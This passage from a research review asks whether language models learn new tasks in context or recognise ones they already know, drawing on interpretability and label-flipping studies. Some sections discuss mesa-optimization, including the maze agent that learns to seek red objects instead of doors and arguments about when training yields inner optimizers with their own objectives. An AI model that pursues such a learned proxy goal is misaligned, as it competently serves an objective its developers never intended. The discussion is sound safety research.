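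These results are strong evidence against the idea that in-context learning amounts to fine-tuning the whole model, but much weaker evidence against a small inner learner. Fine-tuning adjusts seven billion weights to fit eight examples, whereas an inner regression would adjust a few numbers applied to features the model already has. Shen and colleagues tried updating a single matrix in one layer, but they acknowledge that they couldn't search all possible inner models.

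The complaint about training applies less to another paper from von Oswald's group, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023). Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues trained networks only to predict the next item of a sequence, as developers do with language models. In the simplest case, each item is the previous one multiplied by a hidden matrix, which the network has to estimate from the sequence so far. The theory needs each position to hold two successive items, which serve as an input and its answer. The researchers did not supply the items in pairs, but after training, a probe could read the previous item almost perfectly from the first layer's output. An induction head also begins by copying information about the previous item into the current position.

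In a network that reads from left to right, stacking gradient-descent layers gives a slow and biased method. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore propose that the earlier layers transform the input so that one final step is enough. In the two-point example, the query would change from 3 to 3/5.25, and multiplying it by Σxy, which is 5, would give 2.86, the ridge regression answer from the previous section. They report that their trained networks contain a gradient-based learner spread over several layers, and that it can also learn from worked examples, although its training included none.

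These sequences were synthetic and came from narrow families. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) also gives a theoretical reason not to generalize too quickly. It proves that a one-layer transformer without the softmax learns to implement gradient descent if the training data meet a certain condition. When they don't, the network generally learns something else. Even when it learns gradient descent, it recovers the true distribution only under a further condition. Ordinary text might meet such conditions, but neither paper shows that it does.

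### Moving a task from one prompt to another

Other researchers began with language models and looked for traces of the task. In 2023 Hendel, Geva and Globerson took a prompt with worked examples and copied one middle layer's activations at the last token into a prompt with no examples. The model still did the task, so a single vector, or list of numbers, can stand in for a whole set of examples. Eric Todd and colleagues got a similar effect in 2024 with vectors that combined the outputs of several attention heads.

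These task vectors are compatible with both views of in-context learning. A vector might encode a rule that the model worked out from the examples, or it might select a skill already in the weights. In the capitals task it has to be closer to the second, because the examples don't contain the answer.

*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) examined when the vectors form in Google's Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion weights. Vectors extracted after more examples usually worked better in a new prompt, so they do accumulate evidence. But useful ones formed almost exclusively at the token just before an answer. Activations from the other formatting tokens had hardly any effect on most tasks, even though a probe could identify the task from them almost perfectly. With probes alone, the researchers would have wrongly concluded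 that the model had the task ready for use throughout the prompt.

Two of the fourteen simple tasks, counting the colors and counting the fruits in a short list, behaved differently. The model got much better at them with more examples, but even with 32, the vectors recovered less than half of its accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires tracking intermediate results, which the model may not condense into one place. When a prompt combined several tasks, the vector before the answer represented only the first task, and representations of the later ones formed at the commas before their answers.

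The researchers mostly changed one token at one layer, so they could have missed a representation spread over several tokens or layers. Still, the counting tasks make it hard to settle the question by decoding task vectors, because most of the improvement from examples on those tasks must depend on something the vector doesn't capture.

*Task Schema and Binding* (Kim, 2025) argues that recognizing a type of task and binding particular inputs to particular answers are separate mechanisms. In one experiment, Kim gave the model a prompt that paired names with sports, but replaced the output of its late feedforward blocks with their output on a prompt that paired names with foods. The probabilities shifted toward food words in every trial. In another experiment, Kim copied the entire residual stream at one late layer from a prompt that paired Tim with basketball to one that paired him with tennis,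 and the model answered "basketball" 62% of the time.

Kim calls this a double dissociation, which normally means that researchers can disrupt either of two abilities while sparing the other, but the evidence doesn't establish that. Any shift toward food words counted as a success in the first experiment, while the second required one exact word, so the 100% and 62% success rates aren't comparable. The residual stream also includes whatever the feedforward blocks have added to it, so copying it doesn't isolate binding. The paper also reports the binding results inconsistently. In one passage, binding succeeds 83.3% of the time when the model already favors the answer and 41.7% when it doesn't, but in another the figures are reversed.

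The experiments suggest that a model can give the right kind of answer but the wrong specific one. In a small sample of failures, 8 of 11 wrong answers came from another example in the prompt, and none was the answer the model would have given without examples. But remembering that Tim goes with basketball is closer to looking something up than to learning a rule, so Kim's two parts don't correspond neatly to task recognition and task learning.

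### Two circuits in one small network

The clearest evidence comes from networks small enough to trace. Gibson and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K different tables, each giving the probability of every move between ten symbols. They replaced the signal along one internal connection at a time with its average value to find which connections the predictions depended on.

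With many tables, the network formed an induction head and predicted well on new tables too. With few tables, it used a different circuit, which the researchers call a task recognition head. In this circuit, the first feedforward block turns each pair of neighboring symbols into a code λ, and the second attention layer averages the codes:

φ = (1/n) Σ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)

The second feedforward block combines φ with the current symbol to produce the forecast. When the researchers copied φ from a sequence that followed table B into one that followed table A, the network predicted according to table B, so φ works like a task vector in a language model. Probes suggested that φ encoded which stored table was likely to apply, not the frequencies of the moves. In this network, φ therefore served as an index to the stored tables, and an investigator could tell recognition from learning by tracing the connections.

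The circuit a network learns depends partly on which one forms first during training. An induction head takes about as long to form however many tables there are, whereas memorizing takes longer as their number grows. Networks switched from memorizing to using an induction head at about 94 tables. This threshold roughly doubled when the researchers slowed the development of the induction head, and rose about tenfold when they sped up memorization by including the table's identity in the input.

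With slightly more than 94 tables, the network forms the induction head first but later switches to memorizing, which is another case of transience. Gibson and colleagues estimate that beyond about 7,000 tables it would keep the general solution indefinitely, because it couldn't store and retrieve the tables well enough to benefit from memorizing. They extrapolated that number from how quickly the switch slowed down, and a second method gave about 5,000. Their explanation is consistent with Cagnetta and Christensen's conclusion that transience is inevitable unless something limits the network or its training.

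However, the task recognition head can do more than memorize. The researchers built a network that contained only this circuit and could not form an induction head. When they trained it on enough tables and gave φ room for about 100 numbers, one for each possible pair of symbols, it predicted new tables nearly as well as an ideal learner. When they trained it on few tables, it memorized them, even with the same room in φ.

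This supports Demski's blurred boundary better than his weather example does, because more varied data can turn a single design from a recognizer into a learner. It less clearly supports the idea that scaling up the network does the same. When φ had room for fewer than 100 numbers, enlarging it made the number of tables the circuit could usefully memorize grow roughly exponentially. Finding a task vector in a language model is also not enough to determine whether the model is recognizing or learning. We would have to find out what the vector encodes, as Gibson and colleagues did for ten symbols.

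### Is an inner learner an optimizer?

Demski ended by inferring mesa-optimizers from mesa-learners. Hubinger and colleagues call a trained model a mesa-optimizer only if it searches internally using an objective explicitly represented within it, which they call its mesa-objective. The term doesn't imply a separate agent inside the network, since the whole network runs the search.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives an example of why the mesa-objective matters. An agent is rewarded for reaching a door, and every door in its training mazes is red. It could learn to look for doors or for red things and earn the same reward in training. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that had learned to look for red things would navigate competently to a red object instead of a door.

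Hubinger and colleagues count ordinary learning algorithms as optimizers, because these algorithms search through possible parameters for ones that do better on an objective. So a transformer that runs gradient descent on an inner model also seems to count as an optimizer. In the workshop version of *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues use the term similarly, for a network that constructs an internal learning objective and then optimizes it.

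But a network can also get the ridge slope for the two points with one division, 5/5.25, or about 0.95. This doesn't require comparing slopes, and the squared error appears only in the proof that the formula minimizes it. A network that approached 0.95 in a hundred small steps would arguably be searching, while one that divided would not, even if both gave the same output for every input. A single gradient step is harder to classify, because it produces one new slope without evaluating it.

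Two networks with identical outputs on every input are equally safe to use, even if only one of them searches. Hubinger and colleagues could consistently reply that they meant the classification to depend on internal structure, but whether a network searches can matter only indirectly, for instance as a clue to how it will behave on untested inputs or how further training will change it.

Demski's *Selection vs Control* distinguishes two kinds of process. A selection process can try many options and get feedback on each, and only its final choice counts, whereas a controller gets one path through the world, so every decision counts. The bandit task is a control problem because each pull of a lever brings a real gain or loss. A chess program controls its side of the game by searching through possible moves before it makes one. A guided missile might track its target with a simple model of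 the world and steer by formulas, without any search. Demski points out that such a missile would not have a goal in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, which suggests that their definition leaves out some systems we should worry about.

A least-squares learner may use a formula, as the missile does, but it doesn't steer anything. Its objective measures only how well an inner model fits numbers the network has already read, and no later event in the world can change that fit. The objective can still be wrong. Suppose a network trained on data with a noise variance of 0.25 and now reads data with a variance of 4. Given the same two points, it would still predict 2.86 at x = 3, although the higher noise warrants a more cautious 1.67. The forecast is bad, but unlike the agent in the maze, the network isn't competently pursuing a different goal.

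A network that solves a least-squares problem in its forward pass is therefore optimizing if it does so by repeated improvement, but it has a goal only in a very thin sense. Demski's last step is more convincing when the inner learner guides actions, as in the bandit agents. It could also hold for a pure predictor if the text it predicts was written by people who plan. For example, a network might best predict a strong chess player's moves by searching through moves itself. In the comments on Demski's essay, Hubinger wrote that language modeling has every feature needed to produce mesa-optimizers. He may be right, but induction heads, task vectors and inner regressions are not evidence for his claim.

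Search may also be the wrong thing to look for. Hubinger and colleagues assumed that a system that searches will have coherent objectives, but noted in a footnote that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient for coherent objectives. Demski thought that inner searchers were probably the most worrying kind of mesa-optimizer, because they could model the world, including their own training, and make sophisticated plans. He also suggested that a sufficiently efficient network might store the answers and not need to search. An investigator who looked only for search would overlook a network that steers by formulas, as the missile does.

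## Do language models recognize tasks they already know or learn new ones from the prompt?

Nobody has traced in-context learning in a large language model as completely as Gibson and colleagues traced it in their small transformers. Most of the evidence about language models comes from changing the examples in a prompt and seeing how the answers change. Researchers have to decide which answers would show that the model learned something rather than already knew the task. This is difficult because most new tasks consist partly of old ones.

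### What the fiftieth sum could teach

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3's arithmetic with prompts containing 50 solved problems. Right after their paper came out, the blogger nostalgebraist (2020) asked in the post *GPT-3* what so many examples could be for.

GPT-3 might have learned ordinary arithmetic from the numbers in its training text. If so, the examples in the prompt would only show that the user wants arithmetic, and a few would be enough. Or it might have a general ability to work out formal systems, including arithmetic. Then the examples would matter because they would define the symbols, and the model should also be able to learn "fake arithmetics" in which the plus and minus signs mean something else. nostalgebraist allowed that both could be true to some degree, but thought such a general ability would be remarkable in a language model and saw little reason to expect it.

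The fiftieth example could only rule out very strange systems, such as one where "52" means 37 and everything else is normal. Suppose a reader is 99% sure that the problems use ordinary addition and gives the other 1% to a system that matches it on 98% of problems. After 49 ordinary sums, that 1% falls to about 0.37%, and the fiftieth lowers it by less than 0.01 of a percentage point.

This argument describes an ideal reader, which language models are not. Falck and colleagues found that some models' uncertainty shrank too slowly as data accumulated, so a model might need dozens of examples to settle on a task it already knows. A score that keeps rising with more examples is therefore only weak evidence of learning. A score that levels off is better evidence of recognition. For example, nostalgebraist pointed out that on one set of language benchmarks, GPT-3 gained from the first example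 and very little from the rest.

The same post singled out a small experiment that the GPT-3 paper hardly discussed. The researchers told GPT-3 that to "farduddle" is to jump up and down really fast, and it wrote a sensible sentence using the word. It succeeded with all six invented words they tried. The model can't have learned these words in training, but it had learned about jumping, so it only had to attach a new name to a familiar idea. Most of the later tests also leave it unclear how much the model learned from the prompt and how much it had already learned in training.

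In a later review of the post, nostalgebraist stood by most of the criticism and still believed that larger transformers are fundamentally like smaller ones.

### Changing the labels

Researchers studying this question in 2022 and 2023 mostly used classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative, because they could change the labels and leave everything else the same. Their models are now far out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but they show how the behavior varied with model size at the time.

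The table gives the accuracy we would expect on a task with two equally common classes. The experimenters score answers against the ordinary labels in every row except the last, where they use the made-up labels.

| Labels in the examples | If the model only recognizes the task | If it learns the rule from the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | High | High |
| Random | High | About 50% |
| Reversed | High | Near 0% |
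| Meaningless words | About 50% | High |

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested how performance changes when the examples in a prompt have random labels instead of correct ones. They used six language models with 774 million to 175 billion weights and ran each in two ways, either predicting the label from the text or judging how well each label predicts the text. Across 26 datasets, 16 correctly labeled examples usually improved performance considerably over no examples. Switching to random labels lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

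Other features of the examples mattered more. Replacing the example texts with random sentences from elsewhere lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most setups. When the models predicted labels directly, using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points compared with using random labels of the right kind. With the labels removed altogether, the models performed about as poorly as they did with no examples, or worse.

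Min and colleagues concluded that their models did not learn new tasks from the prompt if learning means capturing the connection between inputs and labels in the examples, but that they did if learning also includes adapting to the kind of text, the possible labels and the format. GPT-3 learned in this broader sense on LAMBADA, where the examples mainly showed that the answer should be one word.

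Random labels are a weaker test than they look. In a two-class task, half of them are right by chance, and a reader who is sure of the task would reasonably treat the rest as mistakes. Some of the models also did barely better than guessing on many datasets even with correct labels, so random labels could not lower their accuracy much.

Labels that are always wrong are more informative. Min and colleagues tried these on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and on MetaICL, a small model with extra training in using examples. In three of four comparisons, the models kept 92% to 100% of the benefit of examples. In the fourth, GPT-J's classification score dropped by nearly 10 points, which suggests that it made some use of the pairings.

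Random labels lowered MetaICL's performance by less than 1 point, the smallest drop of any model tested. Min and colleagues suspect that its extra training taught it to rely on simple features of a prompt, such as the format. This is a reason for caution about Demski's forecast, because even training a model specifically to use examples can reward it for recognizing tasks it already knows.

### Does task learning grow with size?

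Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, gave the two abilities the names task recognition and task learning. In their definition, a model is only recognizing the task if the pairings make no difference:

p(y′ | x′, (x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N)) = p(y′ | x′, {x₁, …, x_N}, {y₁, …, y_N})

On the right, the model is given the inputs and the labels, but not which label went with which input. Task learning means using the input-label pairs to learn a new mapping.

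They tested three families of models on 16 classification datasets with correct, random and abstract labels. The abstract labels were numbers, letters or symbols, and the prompts didn't describe the task. Because even "0" is slightly associated with negative reviews, they drew new label assignments for every prompt.

With random labels, performance hardly changed with model size or the number of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million weights, scored about 10 points above chance after eight examples. With abstract labels, small models did about equally well regardless of the number of examples, while large ones improved steadily as examples were added. After 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model and Meta's OPT-66B did as well with abstract labels as with real ones. LLaMA-65B fell slightly short of this but showed the same upward trend. The gains were smaller on a harder task,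 judging whether one sentence follows from another.

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues reversed the labels in the prompt's examples so that they conflicted with the model's existing associations. They report that the answers of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 matched the ordinary labels 90.3% of the time when the examples used those labels, and 22.5% of the time when every label was reversed. A model that had fully adopted the reversed rule would have scored about 10%. The original GPT-3 models dropped only to around 50%, which doesn't fit well with either recognizing a known task or learning a new one, since they no longer relied on the labels' usual meaning but hadn't adopted the reversed one.

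OpenAI had not published the size of text-davinci-002 and had trained it differently from GPT-3, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of size. Google's three PaLM models, with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights, allow a better comparison because they had the same training data. Wei and colleagues found that larger models followed reversed labels more, and the score against the ordinary labels fell as low as 31%. When they used "foo" and "bar" as labels on a test of whether one sentence implies another, the two smaller PaLM models scored close to chance and the largest scored well above it.

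Instruction training mattered as well as size. Google's instruction-trained versions of PaLM learned foo/bar labels better than the originals, by 9.6 points at the smallest size, but their accuracy never fell below chance when the labels were reversed. Instruction training seems to have strengthened both the use of examples and the reliance on the labels' ordinary meanings, so a model can get better at learning by one test and worse by another.

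Longer prompts didn't remove the preference for ordinary labels either. According to *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), LLaMA and Falcon models usually predicted reversed labels significantly less well than ordinary ones, even with as many examples as the experiment's largest contexts allowed. An ideal learner would have lost this preference quickly. If it assumed that one label in ten was wrong, each reversed example would multiply the odds of the reversed rule by nine, so ten examples would outweigh an initial preference of three billion to one. These models therefore learned more than a pure recognizer would, but much less than the evidence in the prompt justified.

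### How much of the rule is new?

A review labeled "foo" still expresses an opinion about a film. A model that can already tell praise from complaint only has to find out which label stands for which. Two labels can be assigned in two ways, so the examples need to supply one bit of information. Learning that the usual two labels have been reversed also takes one bit. Four topic labels can be assigned in 24 ways, so identifying the right assignment takes about 4.6 bits.

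Most of the "task learning" in these experiments may therefore be recognition, with a small amount of learning added. Pan and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility, that a model might connect abstract labels to concepts from its training, which would arguably be an advanced form of task recognition. The general formula for prediction doesn't settle whether a model is recognizing or learning, since a list of possible tasks can include both "foo means positive" and "foo means negative".

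Wei and colleagues also tested a task that required much more learning. Each example was a list of 16 random whole numbers between 1 and 1,000, labeled by whether a hidden weighted sum of them was above or below a threshold. A model may well have learned the general idea of a weighted sum in training, but it can't have learned these particular weights. After 32 examples, the largest version of Codex, OpenAI's model for code, was 19 points better than guessing, and the smaller versions were at most 9 points better.

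The largest model's score is hard to explain as task recognition. Its advantage over smaller models is less certain, because with 100 test questions each score has a standard error of about 5 points. The ability is also modest, with about 69% of answers correct compared with 50% for random guessing.

### A language from a grammar book

Demski had remarked that GPT-3 could not write its Harry Potter parody in an alien language. In 2023, Tanzer and colleagues introduced the closest practical equivalent to that task, a benchmark called Machine Translation from One Book. It requires a model to translate between English and Kalamang, a language with almost no presence on the web. According to *Cartridges* (2025), the materials include a grammar book, a bilingual word list and 375 pairs of sentences. A medium-length selection from the book is about 50,000 tokens long. Researchers still use the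 benchmark, for instance in *SIEVE* (2026).

Recognition can account for a model's English and its general understanding of how languages work, but not for its knowledge of Kalamang words. If a model translates better with the book in its context, it has taken something new from the prompt, but it is hard to tell what. Learning the language would involve reading an explanation of a grammatical rule and applying it to a sentence unlike the ones in the book, but a model could also get a fair score by looking up words and imitating similar sentences.

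*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) separates the book's explanations from its translated examples. It measures quality with ChrF++, which scores a translation out of 100 by how many short character sequences and words it shares with a reference translation. When the model already had the examples, adding the explanations raised the score by 0.7 points when translating into Kalamang and lowered it by 0.3 when translating into English. Neither change was a significant improvement. Leaving out the examples lowered the score by up to 8 points.

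The translated sentences accounted for nearly all the improvement, so the claim that models learned a language from its grammar should be much weaker. Lampinen and colleagues would count this as a failure to learn the same task from different kinds of material. ChrF++ may exaggerate the failure, because a correct verb ending adds only a few matching characters even when it changes who did what to whom. But if the grammar explanations had greatly improved how well the models knew the language, the score should have risen by more than 0.7.

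The models used the sentence pairs somewhat like a phrase book, except that they had to choose and combine the phrases themselves. They neither recognized a task they already knew nor learned a grammar.

### Simple rules on random tokens

Niu and colleagues tested models on made-up strings of random tokens, which are very unlikely to have appeared in the training text, whereas a more familiar-looking test might have. They used 1,000 prompts for each task and tested Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion weights, and several of Meta's Llama models.

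Their simplest test was copying. A prompt contained a random string, some unrelated tokens and then the string again without its last token, which the model had to supply. With strings of ten tokens, the 160-million-weight Pythia model was right 52% of the time and the 410-million-weight model 99%. All the larger models were nearly perfect too. Memorized text can't account for this, but the induction head described earlier would be enough to do the copying.

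But the copying got worse with rare tokens. Niu and colleagues estimated how common a token is from its position in the model's vocabulary, since vocabularies are usually built by adding frequent pieces first. In the largest Pythia model, the correlation between a token's position and copying accuracy was −0.76. Olsson and colleagues had described induction heads as continuing a pattern whatever its tokens are, and a symbolic copying rule would work equally well on any token.

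The difference between common and rare tokens narrowed early in training, then stayed about the same. It was also similar in all the Pythia models large enough to copy. Niu and colleagues conclude that scaling will not remove it. Their evidence comes from models with 410 million to 12 billion weights, so extending the conclusion to much larger models is partly guesswork. The difference may also have a less fundamental explanation. Models have fewer chances during training to learn distinct internal representations for rare tokens, and even a perfectly general copying mechanism would make mistakes if it couldn't tell two tokens apart.

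Another of their tests is stronger evidence against the idea of a general learner, because it uses common words and a simple rule. Each example contains four random words and then repeats one of them, always from the same position. The model has to do the same for four new words. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Position of the word to repeat | Pythia 410M | Pythia 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
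|---|---|---|---|
| First | 61.9 | 77.8 | 87.8 |
| Second | 12.8 | 22.4 | 40.0 |
| Third | 23.3 | 29.7 | 33.8 |
| Fourth | 62.6 | 90.1 | 99.1 |

The largest Pythia model repeated the last of the four words correctly nine times out of ten, but it repeated the second word correctly less than 25% of the time, which is worse than choosing one of the four at random. A model that had learned "repeat the word in this position" should handle every position about equally well, while one that could only continue memorized text should fail at all of them. These models seem to have had useful mechanisms for the ends of a list and almost none for the middle, and making Pythia nearly 30 times larger did not fix this.

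Two other tasks mixed old knowledge with new instructions. In the first, models translated single common words after seeing a few example pairs, and their accuracy rose gradually and predictably with model size. In the second, the prompt stated that two countries had swapped capitals and gave the new capital of one, and the model had to name the new capital of the other. The answer wasn't in the prompt, so the model had to recall the first country's original capital and assign it to the second, against its usual association. Performance on this task fluctuated a good deal during training. Models need both recognition and learning here, and a single score can't show which one failed.

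### Models that switch back and forth during training

The label tests of 2022 and 2023 mostly examined finished models. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (September 2026), Wen, Wu and colleagues instead followed open models through training, using checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers saved along the way. Their results make the older measurements look less reliable.

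Wen and colleagues repeated the reversed-label test on eight sets of texts, with between 24 and 100 examples in each prompt. They tested OLMo 3, with 7 or 32 billion weights, and Apertus, with 8 or 70 billion. A model that only recognized the task would give the ordinary labels, while one that learned from the prompt would give the reversed ones. During training, the models switched between the two. One checkpoint could give the reversed labels, the next the ordinary ones, and a later one might return to the reversed labels. Wen and colleagues call this mode-hopping, and it happened while the training loss and the scores on ordinary benchmarks looked stable.

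Another of their tests uses a prompt of correctly solved sums whose answers count upward (1, 2, 3 and so on). The correct answer to the next sum breaks the sequence, so the model can either continue the count or do the arithmetic. The larger OLMo model did the arithmetic 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% of the time after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Each interval was about 1% of the training up to that point.

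In Wen and colleagues' test, counting and arithmetic both fit every example. They describe counting as the behavior of a "parrot" and arithmetic as "intelligence", but we shouldn't equate these with recognition and learning. Arithmetic is the skill the model already knows, while the counting pattern comes from the prompt. A model that answered with the next number would be picking up something from its context, even if the user didn't want it to. Only the reversed-label test bears directly on task learning.

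Another of their tests depends entirely on recognition. The model reads about 90 unremarkable facts about a historical figure, written as if the person were answering questions, and has to infer who it is. From 2 trillion training tokens onward, the larger OLMo model named Hitler about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on further questions about him, such as who his doctor was, varied between 20% and 95% at neighboring checkpoints. Recognizing the task evidently doesn't guarantee that a model acts on it. Samanta and colleagues found a similar gap in models that identified a type of film viewer but didn't use this to predict ratings.

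The researchers ruled out several mundane explanations for the swings. The swings also appeared in the probabilities behind the answers, so they weren't an artifact of scoring answers as right or wrong. One more training step hardly changed the behavior, so ordinary step-to-step noise in training is an unlikely cause. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them.

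Wen and colleagues suspect that general and shallow mechanisms compete for limited capacity, and that the data in each stretch of training determines which prevails. In a preliminary experiment, they continued training the larger OLMo model on selected data and could make it settle on either counting or arithmetic. This result supports the role of data, but it comes from only one test. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reported that task recognition and task learning also compete during training, and that models with more competition were worse at in-context learning.

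Small networks usually shift in one direction during training, from the generalizing predictor to the memorizing one. The rule that Wurgaft and colleagues fitted to those networks doesn't obviously explain a collapse and full recovery within 2% of a training run. Either their account must be extended to cover real text, or mode-hopping is a different phenomenon.

Checkpoints also did not switch behavior on every task at once. Across checkpoints, accuracy on two sets of film reviews with reversed labels correlated at only 0.43, and the correlation between film reviews and question topics was near zero. These results don't fit a single general learning mechanism that is sometimes on and sometimes off. The correlations were higher in larger models, which is mild evidence that their behavior depends more on something shared across tasks.

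Larger models also followed the prompt more often, and some small ones never did on certain datasets. But the larger models still switched on harder tasks, and when Wen and colleagues compared models after equal amounts of training computation, the larger ones had no clear advantage. These results complicate the older claims about size, because a finished model's score may depend on whether training stopped at a good or bad moment, and the larger model in a comparison has usually had more computation as well. The 2023 experiments found the same trend in several model families, so it is unlikely to be pure luck, but individual scores are less reliable than they once seemed.

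### An invented arithmetic made of sounds

In *AudioICL-Bench*, also published in September 2026, Chen, Lin and colleagues tested models on something close to the fake arithmetic that nostalgebraist had asked for. In each question, a model hears a spoken digit, a percussive sound and another digit. The sound stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication, and its meaning changes from one prompt to the next. A model that recognizes arithmetic but ignores the examples can only guess the operation, which gives an accuracy of about 33%.

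Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni, with 30 billion weights, scored 34.0% without examples, 91.7% with one and 99.7% with three. It clearly learned the meaning of the sound from the prompt, but this was a small amount to learn. If the example and the question used independently chosen sounds, even a perfect learner would average only about 67% after one example, because two times out of three it would have to choose between the two remaining operations. The higher score suggests that the example and question usually shared a sound, so the model only had to determine which of three familiar operations the example used. An operation that no textbook contains would be a much better test of the general ability nostalgebraist describes.

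When the question contained two percussive sounds and three digits, the same model scored 10.0% with five examples, slightly below the 11.1% expected from guessing. The best of the five models tested, a preview of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, reached 14.0%. Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to the difficulty of combining several rules inferred from one prompt. But they limited every answer to 64 tokens, and some of these models might do better with more room to write out their reasoning.

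Qwen3-Omni did well on a task that required several matches in a row. It received two labeled sounds and then a sequence of three sounds, and had to write the labels in order. With five examples it was right 89.0% of the time, so long answers alone were not the problem.

Chen and colleagues also classify it as task learning when a model works out that a clip's label is the number of drum hits in it. Qwen3-Omni's score on this task rose from 0.3% to 68.3% over five examples. But the rule is the same in every prompt, and models already know how to count. The examples show the model that it should count, which is task recognition by nostalgebraist's reasoning. The researchers take the steady rise as a sign of learning, but it could also come from a model being slow to recognize the task. Without a general instruction to look for hidden rules, Qwen3-Omni scored only 5.0% with five examples, so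 part of the difficulty may have been realizing that there was a rule to find.

Models failed other tasks because they didn't perceive the sounds well enough. With five examples, no model decoded a single word of Morse code, and none scored above 14% on tasks about how long a sound lasted. Qwen3-Omni scored only 11.5% on single Morse letters, even with the whole alphabet in the prompt. A model can't learn a rule about dots and dashes if it can't tell them apart. Similarly, the small transformers trained on scrambled digits struggled with color photographs until they got better features.

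Average accuracy on the six tasks that didn't depend on timing rose from 15.6% for Qwen2-Audio to 35.9% for Qwen2.5-Omni and 58.5% for Qwen3-Omni. The first two models both have about 7 billion weights, so size can't explain the first gain.

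## Why might scaling favor general learning, and what works against it?

Scaling usually means adding weights, collecting more data and training for longer, and Demski's forecast doesn't specify which of these should produce general learning. In the small experiments, adding training tasks moved networks toward general learning, while longer training on a fixed set of tasks often moved them back toward memorizing. Extra weights could help with both general learning and memorizing.

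*Towards Auto-Regressive Next-Token Prediction* (2025) treats these inputs separately in theory. For a model trained on K topics, with N sequences per topic and T tokens per sequence, it derives an upper limit on the expected loss that shrinks in proportion to 1/√(KNT). Quadrupling either the number of topics or the number of sequences per topic would halve this limit. A larger model also lowers the limit, but more training iterations raise the generalization error. However, an upper limit doesn't determine which way a real network will change. This limit also applies to an average over sequences, and a network could do well on that average by memorizing the topics.

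Longer training is hard to separate from more data when a model learns from ordinary text, because a model that trains for longer is usually trained on new text instead of repeating old text. New text also contains new tasks, so results from small networks trained on a fixed list of tasks may be a poor guide to language models.

### One procedure or many stored answers

Training that is biased toward compact solutions should favor a learning procedure over a stored list of tasks once there are enough tasks, because the list grows with each added task and the procedure does not. Hubinger and colleagues made this argument about search, which they described as a compressed version of the behavior it produces.

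In their example, a network has to output the path through a single maze. Suppose the path has 10,000 left-or-right turns. Listing them takes 10,000 bits, while a program that can solve any maze might take 3,000. Training with a strong enough preference for short descriptions would find the program, and the network could then solve every maze despite having trained on only one. The saving depends on structure that the cases share. A classifier trained on random noise would save nothing, because no rule is shorter than the list of answers.

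Hubinger and colleagues also offer a simple model of why varied training should favor work done while the network runs. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the range of remaining candidates. Training supplies P bits in total, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, and has to prepare the network for N situations that each need a different policy. Finding an inner procedure that can itself supply x bits in any situation costs f(x) of the total. Training divides the rest among the N situations, so each one gets

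(P − f(x)) / N + x

They assume that training finds the x that maximizes this. They don't specify f, so the results below use f(x) = x² and P = 10,000 as an example.

| Situations (N) | Bits from the inner procedure (x) | Bits of tuning per situation | Total per situation | Total with no inner procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

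The inner procedure contributes almost nothing with ten situations and everything with a thousand. If more training raises P to 100,000 while N stays at 100, the best x is still 50, but the tuning per situation rises from 75 bits to 975, so the inner procedure's share of the total falls from 40% to about 5%. With 1,000 situations, the same increase in training raises x from 100 to 316, because the smaller amount of training was not enough to produce the best procedure. So in this model, more training strengthens the inner procedure only when the data are varied enough to require a stronger one.

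Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes many questionable assumptions. One is that the situations have nothing in common, which isn't true of text. Tuning a network to write recipes in French also helps it write letters in French, so many overlapping tasks may have the same effect as a much smaller N.

The compression argument also implies that increasing a network's size has two opposing effects. A larger network can represent more procedures, so training is more likely to find a good one. But limited size is one of the pressures that make a network compress, and adding weights reduces that pressure. Hubinger and colleagues mention both effects but don't claim to know which is stronger.

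Compressed solutions also take longer to run. Looking up a stored answer is quick, while a search may take many steps, so a limit on computation favors doing the work in advance. Hubinger and colleagues conjectured that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. Commenters on Demski's essay discussed counterexamples. A circuit that runs a search of T steps needs only somewhat more than T parts, whereas a table of answers for every 30-bit input needs over a billion entries. If the search takes 27,000 steps, the search circuit is far smaller. The table becomes competitive only if the search length grows exponentially with input size.

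A transformer's fixed depth limits how much searching or learning it can do before it answers. Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimization to be more likely in systems that can save and recall intermediate results, because this gives them more time to finish a calculation. A language model that writes working notes into its context gets some of this benefit without additional weights.

### What the network has to do before its weights can change

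Hubinger points out that the network itself has to make any adjustment it needs before acting. This is a reason, independent of compression, to expect in-context learning. It normally applies to language-model training too. The network predicts all the tokens in a passage with the same weights, which update only afterward, so any improvement over the course of the passage has to happen in the activations.

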